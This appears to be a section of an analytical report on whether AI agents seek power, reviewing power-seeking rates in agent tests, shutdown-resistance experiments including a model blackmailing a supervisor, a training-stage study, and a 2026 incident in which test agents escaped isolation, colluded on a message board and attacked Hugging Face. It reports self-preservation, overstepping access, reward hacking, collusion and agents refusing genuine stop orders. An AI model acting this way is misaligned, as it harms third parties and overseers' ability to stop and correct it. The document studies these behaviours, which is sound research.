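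Seven models each worked through a sequence of ten tasks ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. A language-model judge flagged power-seeking in 51 of them, and human reviewers agreed on 40 of those. After correction for the judge's errors, the rate of power-seeking was 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at most 1.54% for five other models and zero for Grok 4 Fast.

Even the highest of these rates may overstate how much power-seeking there was. Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the names of the tasks still to come, and it often started on the next one without waiting for instructions, guessing what to do from its name. Azarm and colleagues regard some of this as hallucination. The study may also have missed cases. They told the judge not to flag unnecessary use of administrator rights where this is standard practice. They also checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge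 had passed, and assumed that none of the 2,749 contained power-seeking. If 1% did, there would be about 27 more cases.

In the four conditions, the agent was warned that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, told that someone would review its work for shortcuts, given both messages, or given neither. Before correction, the rate was 2% with neither, 1% with only the warning, and about 2.1% with only the review notice or with both. With 700 tasks per condition, these rates correspond to 14, 7, 15 and 15 cases, so the differences may well be due to chance. They give no sign that the threat of termination increased power-seeking overall. The threat did affect Claude Opus 4.6, which often went back to repair earlier tasks when its pass rate fell below 70%, and openly gave this as its reason.

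Difficulty seems to have mattered more. The judge flagged 8.7% of the tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1% of those that took five or fewer. Longer tasks were still flagged more often after the researchers controlled for differences between the tasks. As with the blocked official route, agents seem to overstep more often when ordinary methods fail. However, a longer attempt also gives an agent more chances to do something the judge will flag.

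In some runs, the researchers sent the agent a security alert that told it to abandon its task and included a code from its original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of these alerts, arguing that an attacker could have copied the code. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of its runs and asked for a signed message. The researchers recorded these refusals separately from power-seeking. Firms want their agents to ignore false orders, so an agent can refuse a real order out of misplaced suspicion rather than a wish to continue its task.

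All the agents had administrator rights in every condition, so the study can't show whether they would have behaved better with fewer rights. It also didn't compare the models' behaviour on tasks they had been trained on and tasks that were new to them.

### Shutdown experiments

Confusing instructions can also make an agent look as if it is resisting shutdown. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that requesting the next problem would start a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

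The models had a task to finish and had not been told to accept shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted 67% of the time when told to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task, but only 2% of the time when told to put shutdown above everything else.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then made the instructions clearer. By Thorstad's account, they told three leading models that they could let the shutdown happen by continuing to request problems, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that they were being shut down so that they could be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more after hearing this, so the result suggests that the models had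 misunderstood what to do or had put the maths problems first.

Thorstad points out that the original experiment involved a single task with no significant harm at stake, and that most of the remaining problem came from one of the 13 models. These are good reasons not to infer that models generally resist shutdown, but they are less reassuring for anyone who has to stop an agent quickly. The finance director may not think to tell the purchasing agent exactly how to let itself be switched off, and a plain request should be enough.

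In another experiment that Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 read the emails of a fictional company. It learned that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Unlike in the maths experiment, the model had power over a person. But it also faced an unusual story and an imminent threat, so we can't tell from this scenario alone which of these led to the blackmail.

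### Whether reinforcement learning increases the tendency

If resources and survival help an agent earn rewards, more reinforcement learning might make it more inclined to pursue them. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for this effect in OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model whose developers have released versions from many stages of training. They gave 16 versions the same 76 questions. In one question, the model is helping to organize a climate conference and discovers that influential sceptics plan to attend and might disrupt it. GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained reasoning on topics such as deceiving people, avoiding shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour.

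| Stage of training | Answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

More than half of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. The rate then peaked early in reinforcement learning and ended at less than half its starting level. In a larger model of the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% before these two stages to 22.4% after them, though the researchers didn't test the versions in between.

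In this part of its training, the model earned rewards for correctly solving problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems. Alparslan and colleagues note that such rewards provide little direct incentive to acquire resources or deceive anyone. The result therefore counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes models more inclined to seek power, but we can infer little from it about an agent rewarded for managing budgets over several months.

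The exact percentages are also uncertain. A second model's judgments of the same answers matched GPT-4o's in 69% of cases on average, and in only 55% at the peak. The researchers limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (pieces of words), which could have cut some off before the model reached its plan. If later versions reasoned at greater length, the limit might explain part of the decline. Above all, the researchers asked the model what it would do and gave it nothing to control. The study varies the amount and type of training, but not the power of the model or how familiar it is with the situations in the questions.

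### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. The tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, but many found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

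METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the scale of the attack. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released publicly.

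According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. They also obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Within OpenAI, they gained administrator rights over the service that supplied them with software, and later over a research cluster. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were not affected.

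Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't solve. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these 198. METR cites the benchmark's creators as saying that about 30% to 40% of the target programs may be impossible to break into through the specified weakness.

The agents had worked out how to produce the required proof without breaking into the programs, but they believed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained it. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scoring system did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

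The agents understood that the attack went beyond their task. METR found that they joined in because they thought it would help everyone on the message board cheat and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. OpenAI also quotes agents that called the attack unethical and refused to take part.

### Power as a means, a wrong goal or a badly specified task

The agents clearly sought power as a means, since nobody had asked them to obtain credentials or control of servers. OpenAI reports that some of them stopped considering how to solve their own tasks and instead looked for access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Agents with many different tasks pursued the same resources, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. But nearly all of them were trying to get past the same scoring system, so their goals were much less varied than the thesis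 requires.

OpenAI's task setup also contributed. The instructions clearly told the agents to use only the specified weakness and warned them that any other method would fail, but some tasks had no solution, and the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI now plans to reward agents for recognizing a broken task and stopping safely. Similarly, in the Gemini experiment, giving agents an approved way to report an obstacle reduced shortcuts.

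Faulty rewards in training probably made the problem worse. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents in one training run increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken. Some received rewards after doing so. One agent that had to recreate a program gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. This is specification gaming rather than goal misgeneralization, because the reward itself was faulty.

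The cooperation between agents comes closer to goal misgeneralization. OpenAI had trained agents to work together on some tasks, and it believes the unauthorized communication began when they carried this habit over to tasks they were supposed to do alone. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have little reason to do this, although the agents that organized these experiments often recruited ones that were almost out of time or already expected to fail.

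One agent paused because it recognized that running its code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorized. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. As long as only people give an agent orders, nobody can tell whether it has learned to obey the people responsible for it or anyone who sounds in charge. The purchasing agent could have the same problem once it exchanges instructions with other agents.

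METR did not investigate how this behaviour arose in training, so the explanation of its origin comes mainly from OpenAI's own analysis. OpenAI also found that unauthorized communication increased during a training run, so the agents may have learned it there directly as well as carrying it over from permitted teamwork. Faulty rewards, a habit applied in the wrong place, and tasks without a safe way to stop probably all contributed.

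The incident supports the premise that seeking power can take agents outside the situations their developers prepared them for. The agents' actions took them from closed test environments to another company's servers. The incident gives much weaker support to the claim that power then brings out a wrong goal, because the agents had probed their surroundings, cheated and used improvised message boards during training, before they had access to Hugging Face. They did much more harm with that access, but nobody measured whether they made worse choices than before.

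After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model tried to compromise its infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. Tests of a model without these may therefore overstate the risk in normal use, and tests with every safeguard may understate the risk when a developer leaves some out, as OpenAI did in the incident.

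The incident also shows why a low risk per agent doesn't make a large group safe. If each of 1,200 agents independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a working password, the chance that at least one finds it is about 70%, and that agent can then share it with the rest on a message board. In the incident, one agent found working credentials for Hugging Face and posted them for the others. Benchmarks that test one agent at a time don't measure the risk from agents sharing what they find.

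### What these results compare

| Evidence | What changes | Agent's power | Agent's familiarity with its position |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Instrumental Choices* | Rules, monitoring, stakes, usefulness of the shortcut, blocked route | Fixed, apart from permission to use one shortcut | Not varied |
| *SysAdmin* | Threat of termination, notice of a review | Fixed | Not varied |
| Shutdown experiments with maths problems | Wording of the instructions | Fixed | Not varied |
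| OLMo-3 study | Stage of training | None, since the model only answers questions | Not varied deliberately |
| Hugging Face incident | Many things at once | Grew during the attack | Probably fell, but nobody measured it |

None of this evidence separates the effect of power from the effect of unfamiliarity. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents' power and the unfamiliarity of their situation changed together, and other agents also began to influence them.

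### An experiment with power and familiarity

Researchers could separate the effects of power and familiarity by testing the purchasing agent in four jobs. Two would give it little power (ordering spare parts and booking repairs), and two would give it a lot (running the annual budget and supervising other purchasing agents). Researchers would train each copy of the agent in one job at each level of power, then test it in all four, so that each copy faced both a familiar and an unfamiliar job at each level.

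| | Trained in this job | Never trained in this job |
|---|---|---|
| **Little power** | For example, ordering spare parts | For example, booking repairs |
| **A lot of power** | For example, running the budget | For example, supervising other agents |

Each copy would train in randomly chosen jobs, so half of the copies would practise supervising other agents and be unfamiliar with the budget. Without this random choice, a high error rate in the unfamiliar jobs might only mean that those jobs were harder.

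Every job would offer the same temptation to avoid a dispute at a department's expense. During training, the experienced buyer would correct a copy whenever it gave in. The tests would show whether the lesson carries over to a new job with little power, and whether it carries over equally well to one with a lot of power.

Every job would have to offer the agent the same benefit from misbehaving and subject it to the same checks. If powerful jobs had weaker checks, an agent with a concealed goal might misbehave in them even if it had practised them. The researchers would also have to distinguish choices that serve the wrong goal from ordinary mistakes, and record how often the agent errs separately from how much harm each error does.

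The following error rates are invented and show some results the experiment might produce.

| Possible result | Little power, familiar | Little power, unfamiliar | A lot of power, familiar | A lot of power, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither matters | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Only familiarity matters | 2% | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Only power matters | 2% | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Both matter separately | 2% | 10% | 10% | 18% |
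| Each makes the other worse | 2% | 5% | 5% | 30% |
| Power makes the agent careful | 5% | 10% | 1% | 2% |

If neither a position's power nor its familiarity affected how often an agent made errors, errors in powerful positions would still do more harm. If only familiarity mattered, the argument could still be right about agents in use, provided that powerful positions are usually unfamiliar to them. Developers could then reduce the problem by letting agents practise in those positions.

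If power alone made the difference, the danger would be real, but the argument would be wrong about its cause. Something about power itself would be changing the agent's choices, and the kind of practice used in the experiment would not be enough to prevent that. If power made the agent more careful, fewer errors would at least partly offset the higher stakes.

The strongest evidence for the argument would be that power and unfamiliarity make each other's effects worse. Researchers can measure this by subtracting the effect of unfamiliarity at low power from its effect at high power. In the fifth row, this gives (30 − 5) − (5 − 2) = 22 percentage points. When each has a separate effect, the result is (18 − 10) − (10 − 2) = 0.

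Real effects could be much smaller and would then require many runs. Suppose the error rate is 2% in three of the combinations and 5% when the agent has a lot of power in an unfamiliar job, a difference *d* of 3 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each combination needs about

n = 7.84 × [sum of p(1 − p) over the four error rates]/d² = 7.84 × 0.1063/0.0009 ≈ 930

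runs, or roughly 3,700 in total. That is more than twice as many as in *Instrumental Choices*. The formula treats all runs as independent, so the researchers would need still more if they repeatedly tested a few copies of the agent.

This design gives the agent a position of power, so it doesn't test whether the agent would seek one. The researchers could add a stage in which some copies can ask for a powerful job, then compare those that ask with copies assigned the same job at random. If the copies that asked made more errors in the job, the firm would have a reason to be wary of giving a larger budget to an agent that keeps requesting one.
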